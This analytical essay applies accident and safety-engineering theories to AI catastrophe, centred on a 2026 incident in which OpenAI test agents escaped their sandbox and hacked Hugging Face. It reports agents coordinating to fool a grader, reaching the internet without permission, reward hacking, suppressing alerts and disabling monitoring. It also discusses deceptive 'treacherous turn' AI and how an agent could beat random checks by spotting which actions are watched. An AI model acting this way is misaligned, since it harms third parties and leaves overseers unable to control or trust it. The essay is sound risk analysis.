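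OpenAI at first thought the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic grader worked so that they could fool it. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or data.

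### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI's technical report shows that its staff had several chances to notice the danger before they connected their agents with the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team observed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | The agents' activity continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
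| 5 July | After the shared service crashed, responders found that someone had taken control of it | Staff rebuilt the service and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | No alert that staff connected with Hugging Face | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert pointed to unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
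| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |

Making the link took nine days from the start of the break-in and 55 days from the first observation in May. The alert on 19 July was also partly luck, because agents triggered it by attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Without that second attack, the investigation might have taken longer.

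Monitoring had worked on 27 June, when responders knew that agents were using an improvised message board. A week later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not appreciate that the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. But important alerts are easy to pick out in hindsight, and it is unclear how many other alerts the same staff had rightly dismissed.

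California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also says that OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control, whereas OpenAI's report says its own staff found the evidence and made contact. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that a company spokesperson told the Associated Press the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Anthropic's four incidents give that reply some support, though they do not excuse the decision to continue the test in June.

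### What each theory explains

The comparison in this table is this reference's own analysis and does not come from CAIS or the investigators.

| Theory | Sign error, 2019 | Break-in, 2026 | Remedy | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of defence | No safeguard stopped the run overnight | OpenAI had removed some layers, and a shared service offered a way around others | Independent barriers | Agents that search for the holes |
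| Complexity and coupling | Two reversed signs combined to produce fluent, offensive text | Impossible tasks, persistent agents and a shared service combined | Fewer shared services, more pauses | People had time to stop both |
| Organizational habits | Raters could not halt training | Staff saw a near miss and let the test go on | Let anyone stop a run, and investigate before resuming | Why the models behaved as they did |
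| Control structure | Raters had feedback without control, and researchers had control without feedback | Warnings did not give leaders an accurate picture | Decide who must know what, and who must act | How to predict what a model will do |
| Drift | Almost nothing, since one change caused it | Training rewarded agents for going out of bounds, and staff carried on after warnings | Track small changes over time | Whether commercial pressure affected the staff |

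OpenAI adopted the most obvious remedy for the break-in under the Swiss cheese model, calling in its report for "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls". In a later experiment, it found that the instructions and software surrounding its models in ChatGPT could make them over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. OpenAI had deliberately omitted such layers of protection, which makes sense when measuring a model's full abilities but makes safety depend more on isolation.

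Kroll and colleagues criticize the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failures are random. Suppose that a barrier stops 99.99 per cent of attempts to get past it, and that 1,200 agents each make ten independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9999¹²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

or 70 per cent. If the successful agent then tells the others, the barrier is worth little to anybody. The numbers are invented, but they show why a failure rate that sounds safe for one attempt may not be safe for a crowd.

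Reason's latent conditions explain more than the layers do. In early July, OpenAI repaired the shared service but kept running a test with impossible tasks. It also kept using a model that had trained during the weeks when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet. Agents running on that model set up a new message board on 8 July. In Reason's terms, OpenAI had dealt with active failures but left in place the latent conditions that produce them.

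OpenAI also describes the incident as the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which sounds like one of Perrow's normal accidents. Kroll and colleagues think it is a common misconception that disasters are freak accidents of this kind, because people usually knew about the hazards beforehand and did not act. The warnings in May and June support their view, as does OpenAI's ability to stop the test at any time without endangering anyone, an option that operators of a reactor or an aircraft rarely have.

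Perrow's theory fits the agents themselves better. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 533 were active on the message board at the height of the attack, and that more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. The agents were tightly coupled to one another, but their human supervisors had two weeks to respond between the alert in June and the break-in.

Of the five approaches, Leveson's gives the clearest account of the sign error. The problem was visible only to people who could not stop it, because everyone who could was asleep. Better raters would have made the result worse, since the model was learning to do whatever they disliked most. In 2026 communication broke down higher up, between the on-call staff and the leaders. The breakdown also extended to the state because, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out, California's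 new AI law did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

The most surprising fit is between Rasmussen's theory and the training process. He described people trying small variations in their work under pressure that favoured the cheaper and easier ones. Reinforcement learning does something similar by design, since a model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that earn rewards. OpenAI found that agents in training had sometimes earned full marks by accessing things they were not meant to touch. One agent that had to recreate a hidden program gained access to the original and copied it. Such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack.

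The case for drift among OpenAI's staff is weaker. The complaint blames the company's internal culture and, according to Xinhua, alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the figures are right, staff may have come to regard such incidents as normal, as NASA's engineers did with damaged seals. But the list could also be long because the company looked hard for near misses. No court has yet ruled on the claims. The timeline also does not show whether a deadline influenced the decision to resume testing on 7 July.

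### What changed afterwards

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. Its longer-term plans include stricter isolation and two separate layers of network controls. It is also extending its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. Before the incident, this monitoring focused mainly on coding agents that staff used internally, rather than on research tests.

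The most important change may be that the responsible teams now have 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Somebody would therefore have to show that it was safe to continue a test like the one in June, which went on because nobody thought stopping it was necessary. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if the staff on call don't respond, which would have helped in 2019, when the researchers were asleep.

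OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but staff had already received an alert two weeks before the break-in, so another would have helped only if they had acted on it. The monitoring may also not be independent of the agents. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's discovery, announced in October, that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

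Hugging Face made changes too, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a serious warning now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Two representatives in Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* says the bill cites the incident and would require large developers to have technical means of throttling their systems. This requirement resembles Toyota's cord, but OpenAI could already stop its test in June and lacked a rule that told staff when to do so.

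Outsiders still know much less about the company than about the agents. Wijk and colleagues had access to over a thousand full transcripts, but their work did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies or the earlier incidents in training. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though they say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. The account of what staff knew and decided therefore relies mainly on OpenAI's own statements. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, a presidential commission examined the operators, the manufacturer and the regulator.

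A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* asked for the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when investigating US crashes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called for independent investigations to trace an agent's misbehaviour to its training and check whether the developer's remedies address the causes. To satisfy Leveson or Vaughan, investigators would also have to ask why the on-call staff thought it reasonable to let the test continue.

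### Was the break-in an accident?

The sign error was plainly an accident, because nobody wanted the result and the model had no plan. The break-in is harder to classify. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, calls it an "accidental cyberattack", which is accurate if only people's intentions count, since nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face.

The agents, however, broke into Hugging Face's systems deliberately. They divided up the work and looked for ways to hide their cheating from the grader. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' written reasoning that the agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because it would help the group. At least one agent refused to take part and called another's actions malicious. OpenAI had given the agents the goal of solving the test, but they came up with the aim of fooling the grader,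 and the attack that served it, on their own. The theories in the table were made for accidents in which the equipment, such as a stuck valve, has no aims and does not plan.

In CAIS's scheme, the break-in belongs partly to organizational risks and partly to rogue AIs. The California complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" systems as science fiction and blames OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. The two explanations are compatible, since the agents' aims explain why they attacked and the company's decisions explain why they could. But the agents' aims also affect how well a repair works. Once the sign in Ziegler and colleagues' code was corrected, it would stay correct unless somebody changed it, whereas OpenAI's agents found another way onto the internet within about a day after the tests resumed.

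## How an accident could become a catastrophe

Neither of OpenAI's accidents did lasting damage to society. The accidents behind the borrowed theories were far worse, but the world recovered from those too. After Three Mile Island, engineers could still improve reactors. Nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe, because humanity would not recover. CAIS therefore has to explain how an accident at an AI company, or a series of accidents, could become an existential catastrophe.

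### When recovery is impossible

In the textbook, Hendrycks starts from the classic measure of risk, which multiplies the probability of an accident by its severity. He then adds two factors that depend on the people at risk:

Risk = Probability × Severity × Exposure × Vulnerability

If a floor is slippery, exposure rises with the number of people who cross it, and probability rises with how slippery it is. A fall on marble is more severe than a fall on carpet, and people with fragile bones are more vulnerable. Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 equation combined probability and severity into a single factor, hazard. Both versions divide the product by "ability to cope" to account for recovery after the accident.

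Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to choose 10,000 drug doses a year (exposure), and 0.1 per cent of them are wrong (probability). A wrong dose would keep an otherwise healthy person in hospital for two extra days (severity), and this hospital's patients take 1.5 times as long to get better (vulnerability). The total is

10,000 × 0.001 × 2 × 1.5 = 30

extra days in hospital a year. If an antidote halves the recovery time, the ability to cope is 2 and the total falls to 15 days. Halving any one of the four factors would do just as much good, so the hospital can choose whichever is cheapest.

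This equation is no better than the 2022 version at ranking existential hazards, because its result grows without limit as the ability to cope approaches zero. Hendrycks calls such a danger a risk of ruin, meaning the permanent destruction of a whole system. He gives two examples, a large asteroid and "sufficiently powerful rogue AIs", and does not include an organizational accident.

The equation also can't show how a small accident turns into a large one. Hendrycks calculates the risk from each hazard separately and adds the results, which makes sense only if the hazards are independent. A wet floor and a power cut may each be minor, but together they leave people crossing a wet floor in the dark. About thirty pages later, he argues that AI risks combine in this way.

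### Accidents far larger than the average

Hendrycks uses the term "tail events" for rare events with very large effects, which fall between large accidents and ruin. If 1,000 incidents each harm four people, the average is four. One more incident that harms 10,000 people raises the average to about 14, although the typical incident still harms four.

Human height does not produce tail events. Nobody is 100 metres tall, so the tallest person in a crowd hardly affects the average. In the music industry, by contrast, the most successful 1 per cent of artists earn about 77 per cent of the revenue. If the severity of AI accidents is distributed like musicians' incomes, a long record of minor accidents is a poor guide to how bad the worst could be.

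A black swan, in the textbook's sense, is a tail event that most people did not foresee. The COVID-19 pandemic was one, even though epidemiologists had warned governments for years. The next great earthquake in California will not be one, because people already expect it.

Hendrycks thinks long tails are likely in highly connected systems, where one event can quickly set off many others. This is close to what Perrow meant by tight coupling, and it is the best link between accident theory and catastrophe. For instance, if AI systems controlled weapons, one mistaken decision might trigger many others and start a "flash war".

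However, a long-tailed distribution of harm does not have to include extinction. A forest fire stops when it runs out of fuel. Hendrycks's examples include the financial crisis of 2007–2008 and the pandemic, and neither came close to ending civilization. Anyone who thinks an AI accident could end civilization has to explain why nothing would stop the damage from growing.

Tail events also make risks hard to calculate. Hendrycks imagines a lottery with a 99.9 per cent chance of winning $15 and a 0.1 per cent chance of losing $10,000. On average, a player gains about $5 a ticket. If the chance of losing is really 0.3 per cent, the player loses about $15 on average, and the break-even point is about 0.15 per cent. Nobody can estimate the probability of a black swan that precisely, so Hendrycks distrusts explicit cost-benefit comparisons in such cases. The same reasoning counts against the numerical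 targets for existential risk in both CAIS texts, since no company or government could show that it had met them.

He recommends paying attention to extremes instead of averages, because a river that is four feet deep on average can still be deep enough to drown in. Suppose that each new generation of AI makes the world 10 per cent richer but has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it. After 100 generations, wealth averaged over all the possible outcomes is about 5,000 times its original level, but there is only a 37 per cent chance that anyone is still alive. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point against people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Some of these people say that humanity loses access to another galaxy with every year of delay. The Overview replies that humanity could lose access to the whole cosmos if it goes extinct.

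Hendrycks warns against several ways of playing down such risks. Waiting for more information may mean waiting until it is too late. That something has never happened is weak evidence that it never will. And if precautions prevent a disaster, people may conclude that the precautions were unnecessary. Each warning is reasonable, but together they make the fear of a black swan hard to test, because a decade without a disaster could mean that the danger was never real, that it is still to come, or that the precautions worked. Hendrycks accepts that a lack of evidence counts against a risk if some evidence should have appeared by now. To use that test, people who expect a catastrophe would have to say which smaller accidents they expect first, and roughly when.

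### The argument from drift

The textbook's most direct attempt to connect accident theory with existential risk is a two-page section called "Drift into Failure and Existential Risks". It develops a shorter discussion in the Overview of how the four sources of risk affect one another. Put together, the argument of Hendrycks and his colleagues runs roughly as follows:

1. AI could worsen existing problems, such as inequality, disinformation and the automation of work, until humanity could no longer recover from them.
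2. Risks that would not be existential on their own can combine to cause an existential catastrophe.
3. Such a catastrophe would have no single root cause, and nobody can predict or prevent every combination of events that might lead to it.
4. People who work only on the risks that look existential will therefore miss some of the ways in which a catastrophe could happen.
5. So reducing existential risk takes broad measures, such as regulation and better safety cultures, as well as research on particular threats.

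The first premise is plausible but incomplete. As social problems get worse, voters, courts, unions and rivals usually push back. This is an example of what Hendrycks calls negative feedback, a process that damps a change. A problem can become permanent only if something weakens that resistance. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest how AI might do so, for example by letting a government watch everyone and become almost impossible to overthrow. But this explanation draws on political theory and the abilities of AI, and draws little on the study of accidents.

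Risks can combine, and nobody can foresee every combination, so it is not obvious how anyone could know that a broad measure would help. Hendrycks warns that interventions in complex systems can backfire, and gives the example of spraying particles into the atmosphere to cool the planet. The best answer is that some measures are useful in many combinations. Good information security, for instance, helps whether the thief is a spy, a criminal or a disgruntled employee.

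A heading in the textbook suggests that broad interventions may be more effective than narrow ones, but the summary concludes only that both are likely to be necessary. Few people would disagree with that, and it does not help a government with a fixed budget decide how much to spend on each.

"Drift" is also a looser idea here than in Rasmussen's account of companies, where pressures to save money and effort push work towards a boundary. The AI race might put similar pressure on a whole civilization. Hendrycks adds that a war could make matters worse, because people facing an urgent threat may neglect AI safety or hurriedly give AI systems more power. But regulators, customers and rivals may notice the danger in a drifting company, whereas a civilization has nobody outside it to do so. There is also no record of earlier civilizations drifting into extinction that could show how often it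 happens.

### From a race to a pandemic

Hendrycks illustrates combined risks with a chain of events in which an AI race leads a company to spend less on information security, a powerful model leaks, and someone uses it to release a deadly pathogen. The table adds a last step to his example, since a pandemic is not necessarily existential.

| Step | What explains it | Does it need a malicious person or a misaligned AI? |
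|---|---|---|
| The company cuts its security budget | Cost pressure, as in Rasmussen's theory | No |
| The model leaks | Latent conditions and failures of control | Only if someone steals it |
| Someone makes a pathogen with its help | The model's abilities and the user's motives | Yes, in Hendrycks's version |
| The pathogen starts a pandemic | A deliberate release, then contagion | Yes, for the release |
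| Humanity never recovers | How deadly the pathogen is and how well societies cope | No, though someone may have designed it to be unusually deadly |

Accident theory explains the first two steps well but barely explains most of the others. A pathogen could be released by accident, without a malicious person, as when anthrax escaped from the laboratory at Sverdlovsk. A well-meaning scientist might use an AI model to study a dangerous virus and then accidentally release the virus. But that scientist could probably have used the model with the company's permission, so this scenario would not require the race or the leak.

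Hendrycks and colleagues give the least attention to the last step, from a disaster to an existential one. They write that the Black Death is believed to have killed 200 million people, equivalent to four billion today. Humanity recovered, so even a disaster on that scale would not necessarily be existential by CAIS's definition. They argue that an engineered pathogen could be deadlier or more contagious than any natural one, and could spread around the world before anyone had a defence. Biologists would have to judge whether such a pathogen could prevent recovery.

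Accident theory can still identify a good place to break the chain. Suppose that, over ten years, a model has a 25 per cent chance of leaking if security is poor and a 5 per cent chance if it is good. Suppose also that a leak has a 2 per cent chance of leading to the release of an engineered pathogen, which in turn has a 1 per cent chance of ending civilization for good. With poor security, the risk is

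0.25 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.00005

or one in 20,000. Good security lowers it to one in 100,000. Vaccines that made the last step five times less likely would achieve exactly the same reduction. A measure can therefore prevent a catastrophe even if the theory behind it does not explain what would make the event catastrophic.

In another of the Overview's chains, a race and poor organizational safety lead researchers to mistake more capable models for safer ones. Development speeds up, leaving less time to learn how to control the models, and a company releases one that escapes human control. No one acts maliciously, but the catastrophe depends on a misaligned AI. The same is true of what Hendrycks and colleagues call gain-of-function research, in which a company deliberately trains a harmful model to study it. If the model escaped, the release would be accidental, but the danger would come from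 what the company had trained it to do. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* similarly lists involuntary release as one of five ways a misaligned AI too powerful to stop could come into use.

A war that nobody wants is the strongest example of a catastrophe caused purely by accident. During the Cuban missile crisis, US warships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The crew had no radio contact and did not know whether a war had begun. According to the Overview, the captain and the political officer both agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo, and on any other submarine there, their agreement would have been enough. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla commander, happened to be aboard and talked the captain out of it.

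A war that began this way would not have required malice, because both sides had already built the weapons and were ready to use them. If AI systems made such decisions in seconds, there might be no time for anyone to do what Arkhipov did. Perrow's theory fits this case well, since the danger lies in fast, poorly understood interactions between opposing forces. But the destructive power would come from nuclear weapons, and it is uncertain whether even a large nuclear war would make recovery impossible.

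### Rival accounts

Other writers have explained AI catastrophe without relying much on accident theory. Hendrycks and colleagues' account of rogue AI draws heavily on "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI", by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. They reduce Carlsmith's argument to three premises, which they call plausible but not certain. First, companies and states will have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents. Second, agents that people can fully control are probably harder to build than flawed ones that still seem worth using. Third, some of the flawed agents will deliberately seek power over humans.

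The last premise rests on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an agent that has to fetch coffee cannot do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite an OpenAI experiment in which agents playing hide-and-seek learned to build shelters, although they were rewarded only for staying hidden. Building a shelter in a game is very different from seeking power over people, so this is weak evidence for the premise. But the account explains why the harm would keep growing, since an AI that sought power could use the power it had to gain more and to resist anyone who tried to stop it.

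Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, look instead at the situations that lead competent people to take risks. They complain that discussions of accidents and misuse cover only the last step before the harm. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person it had detected in time to stop. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to avalanches, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

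Their complaint applies to the narrow meaning of "accident" in machine learning more than to Rasmussen or Leveson, who would have asked much the same questions about Uber. But structural risk also includes harm that happens when nobody makes a mistake and every machine works. Historians still debate the view that Europe's railways helped cause the First World War because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. AI might similarly make nuclear war more likely by helping one country track another's missiles and submarines. The second country might then feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if neither had given AI any control over its weapons.

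In a discussion titled *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah draws another distinction. He thinks that calling harm from a product an accident suggests that somebody is to blame, as many people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes, while calling the problem structural suggests that no particular person or organization was in the wrong. This matches CAIS's division quite well, because its section on organizational risks criticizes careless companies, while its section on the AI race describes a situation that could trap even careful ones.

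Two more recent accounts are closer to the argument from drift. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive risks with accumulative ones, in which smaller social and ethical harms build up until they cross a critical threshold. Kasirzadeh objects that the philosopher Toby Ord's view, that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history", overlooks this slower route. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version of it in which the harms gradually weaken society's resilience, and then a critical event triggers the catastrophe. Rasmussen similarly said that an ordinary mistake can set off a disaster in a company whose safeguards have eroded.

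*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence over society through ordinary trends and incentives, without a final shock, hostile AI or any single breakthrough. In one version, businesses replace workers with AI until people can't earn enough to meet their basic needs. In a similar story in the Overview, companies hand over more and more work to AI to keep up with their rivals. The economy becomes too fast for people to follow, and they lose the skills to run it. That story ends with selfish AI systems pursuing their own goals, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could be catastrophic without such systems.

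| Account | What makes the harm grow | Does it need a hostile person or AI? |
|---|---|---|
| CAIS's argument from drift | Risks worsen one another in ways nobody foresees | Often, in CAIS's examples |
| Power-seeking AI | The AI uses its power to gain more and to resist control | Yes, an AI with goals that conflict with ours |
| Structural risk | AI changes incentives until careful people take dangerous risks | No |
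| Accumulative risk | Smaller harms build up past a critical threshold | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions come to depend less and less on people | No |

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the slower accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, points out that both assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. That is a large assumption, since a society in growing trouble might restrict AI, or become too poor or disorganized to keep developing it. CAIS's argument from drift has the same problem. A single powerful AI that seized control, by contrast, would leave society less time to react.

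### Mechanism, predictions and remedies

If accident theory is a distinct explanation of AI catastrophe, its mechanism, predictions and remedies should differ from those of the rival accounts.

Safety engineering describes several ways control can be lost. Safeguards can fail together, small faults can interact, managers can act on misleading feedback, and standards can slip. It mostly does not explain what would make the loss permanent. In CAIS's examples, permanence usually comes from a contagious disease, nuclear weapons, a government that cannot be removed, or an AI that resists correction. Tight coupling is a partial exception because it explains how a failure spreads, but a cascade through thousands of connected AI systems would still have to cause damage that people could not repair.

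If accident theory is right, a catastrophe should usually follow smaller accidents and ignored warnings, and well-run companies should have fewer of them. The Overview's story of a careless company fits this pattern, because executives ignore a clear warning. Another of its stories, "Treacherous Turn", has no such warning. A company tests a new AI system thoroughly and retrains it whenever it fails, but the system learns to behave well in the tests and turns against people only when shutting it down has become extremely costly. If the greatest danger is an AI that deceives its makers, even a careful company with a clean record could cause the catastrophe.

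Researchers could begin to test this by comparing companies that have similar models but manage them differently. If the better-run companies had just as many serious incidents, accident theory would look much weaker. The comparison would depend on companies reporting incidents honestly, and it would not detect an AI that was still waiting for an opportunity to cause harm. The incidents of 2026 do not settle the question, because ignored warnings and the agents' own aims both contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face.

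Hendrycks also weakens the prediction with his discussion of black swans. If a catastrophe could come without warning, a lack of smaller accidents is not reassuring. That may be true, but someone who expects disaster whether or not smaller accidents come first has not made a prediction that those accidents can test.

Accident theory is most useful for the remedies it suggests, such as studying near misses, giving junior staff the power to stop a test, and letting every approval expire when a model changes. Carlsmith's argument leads mainly to research on controlling AI, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe call for international norms and institutions. Neither would lead a company to adopt these measures. Some remedies do overlap, since the international off-switch that Hendrycks and colleagues propose for rogue AI is a kind of fail-safe, a feature that keeps a system from doing harm when it fails.

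But many of these remedies depend on learning from failure. Shipowners learned from the sinking of the *Titanic* to carry more lifeboats, but nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe. An AI company would have to learn everything it needs to know from smaller accidents, which may not resemble the catastrophe it needs to prevent. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* similarly warns that safety techniques that work on present systems but fail on more powerful ones could create a false sense of security.

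### When the hazard has aims

The strongest objection to using accident theory for AI comes from the Overview itself, which treats rogue AI as the one risk unique to the technology. Hendrycks and colleagues write that oil spills and nuclear contamination are hard to clean up but do not resist the people trying to contain them. An AI whose goals conflict with ours might resist, for example by making backup copies of itself in case someone switched it off.

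Accident models mostly assume that the parts of a system have no aims. A valve does not look for the moment when nobody is watching it. Suppose that a company checks one in ten of an AI agent's actions at random, and that the agent takes 30 harmful actions. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

or 96 per cent. If the agent can tell which actions the company will check, and behaves well in those, the chance is zero. The company's records would look the same as if the agent were harmless. More checks of the same kind would not help, and neither would a better safety culture, unless it led someone to doubt the checks.

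Hendrycks defines a threat as a hazard with malicious or adversarial intent. This would cover an AI that works against its operators, but his examples are hackers, hostile states and people who tamper with training data. He also suggests ways to control an AI that is becoming too powerful, such as disconnecting it from the internet, restoring an earlier version, or using other AI systems to disempower it. An AI that expected these measures could prepare for them, so a company would need to test them against a system that was trying to defeat them.

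Leveson's theory offers a good reply, because a failure to enforce a safety constraint counts as an accident whatever the person or system being controlled wants. Prisons, for example, control people who have strong reasons to look for gaps in security and may be good at finding them. When a prisoner escapes, investigators can still ask what the guards knew, what power they had to act, and why they misunderstood the state of the prison. They can ask the same about an AI company whose model has escaped. In "Treacherous Turn", the company had authority over its AI and plenty of feedback, but the AI had learned to make that feedback misleading.

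The reply shows that accident theory still applies, but it makes the word "accident" less informative. If every loss of control counts as an accident, whatever the reason for it, calling a catastrophe an accident does not explain why control was so difficult. For a prison, that explanation includes the prisoners' wish to leave. For a rogue AI, it would include the AI's goals, how it acquired them, and how much more capable it was than its overseers. Prison guards also have the advantage of understanding prisoners fairly well and being about as intelligent.

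A company that followed Leveson's advice would therefore want feedback that its AI could not fake. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend research that might provide it, including work on making models report their internal states honestly and on finding hidden dangerous abilities. They put this research in their section on rogue AI, and describe controlling AI as a more technical problem than the other three sources of risk.
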